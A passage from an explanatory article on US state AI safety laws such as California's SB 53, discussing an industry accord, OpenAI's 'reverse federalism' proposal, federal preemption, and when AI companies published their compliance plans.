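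The accord calls for companies to use outside auditors, which SB 53 doesn't require. But a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. It might still violate California law if it falsely claimed that an outside auditor had found its models safe, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The accord can't override state law, so companies that signed it must also comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

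OpenAI has promoted another way of getting a single national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". It wants states to pass closely matching laws before Congress sets national rules, reversing the usual order. Together, these laws would work as a national standard and could later become the basis of a federal one. California, New York and Illinois already come close to this.

This is a considerable change for OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Meta, Alphabet and the trade group TechNet did too, and all four preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law's "biggest danger" was the precedent of states leading on AI instead of Congress. OpenAI now sees state leadership as an opportunity, perhaps because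 Congress had passed nothing and three similar laws are easier to follow than fifty different ones.

Matching laws would also save money for smaller companies that sell across the country. But if a state then wants stronger rules, companies can object that it is breaking the common standard. If California adopts its November recommendations in 2027, its law will no longer match New York's or Illinois's. OpenAI's response will show whether it wants the states to lead or mainly wants them to keep their rules at the current level. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to cover models under test, which suggests that it can accept some additions.

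### Have companies been waiting for Congress?

The threat of preemption doesn't seem to have stopped companies from publishing their first plans. Anthropic released its California plan eight days after Trump's order of December 2025, and xAI dated its plan eleven days after that. xAI has fought California in court over training data, so the fact that it published a plan naming SB 53 suggests it found this law easier to accept.

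OpenAI's delay is harder to interpret. It may have waited because it expected Congress to override the law, or it may have thought that its Preparedness Framework was enough. It published its California plan in late May, about a week before Roll Call reported on the draft with the three-year preemption. If OpenAI was hoping for preemption, it might have benefited from waiting a little longer.

Companies also had little to gain by holding back, since they had already written most of the material. Preemption would save them far more if it removed the Illinois audit or California's proposed standards. As those requirements approach, companies will have a stronger reason to delay hiring auditors, sue, or press Congress to cap what states can require.
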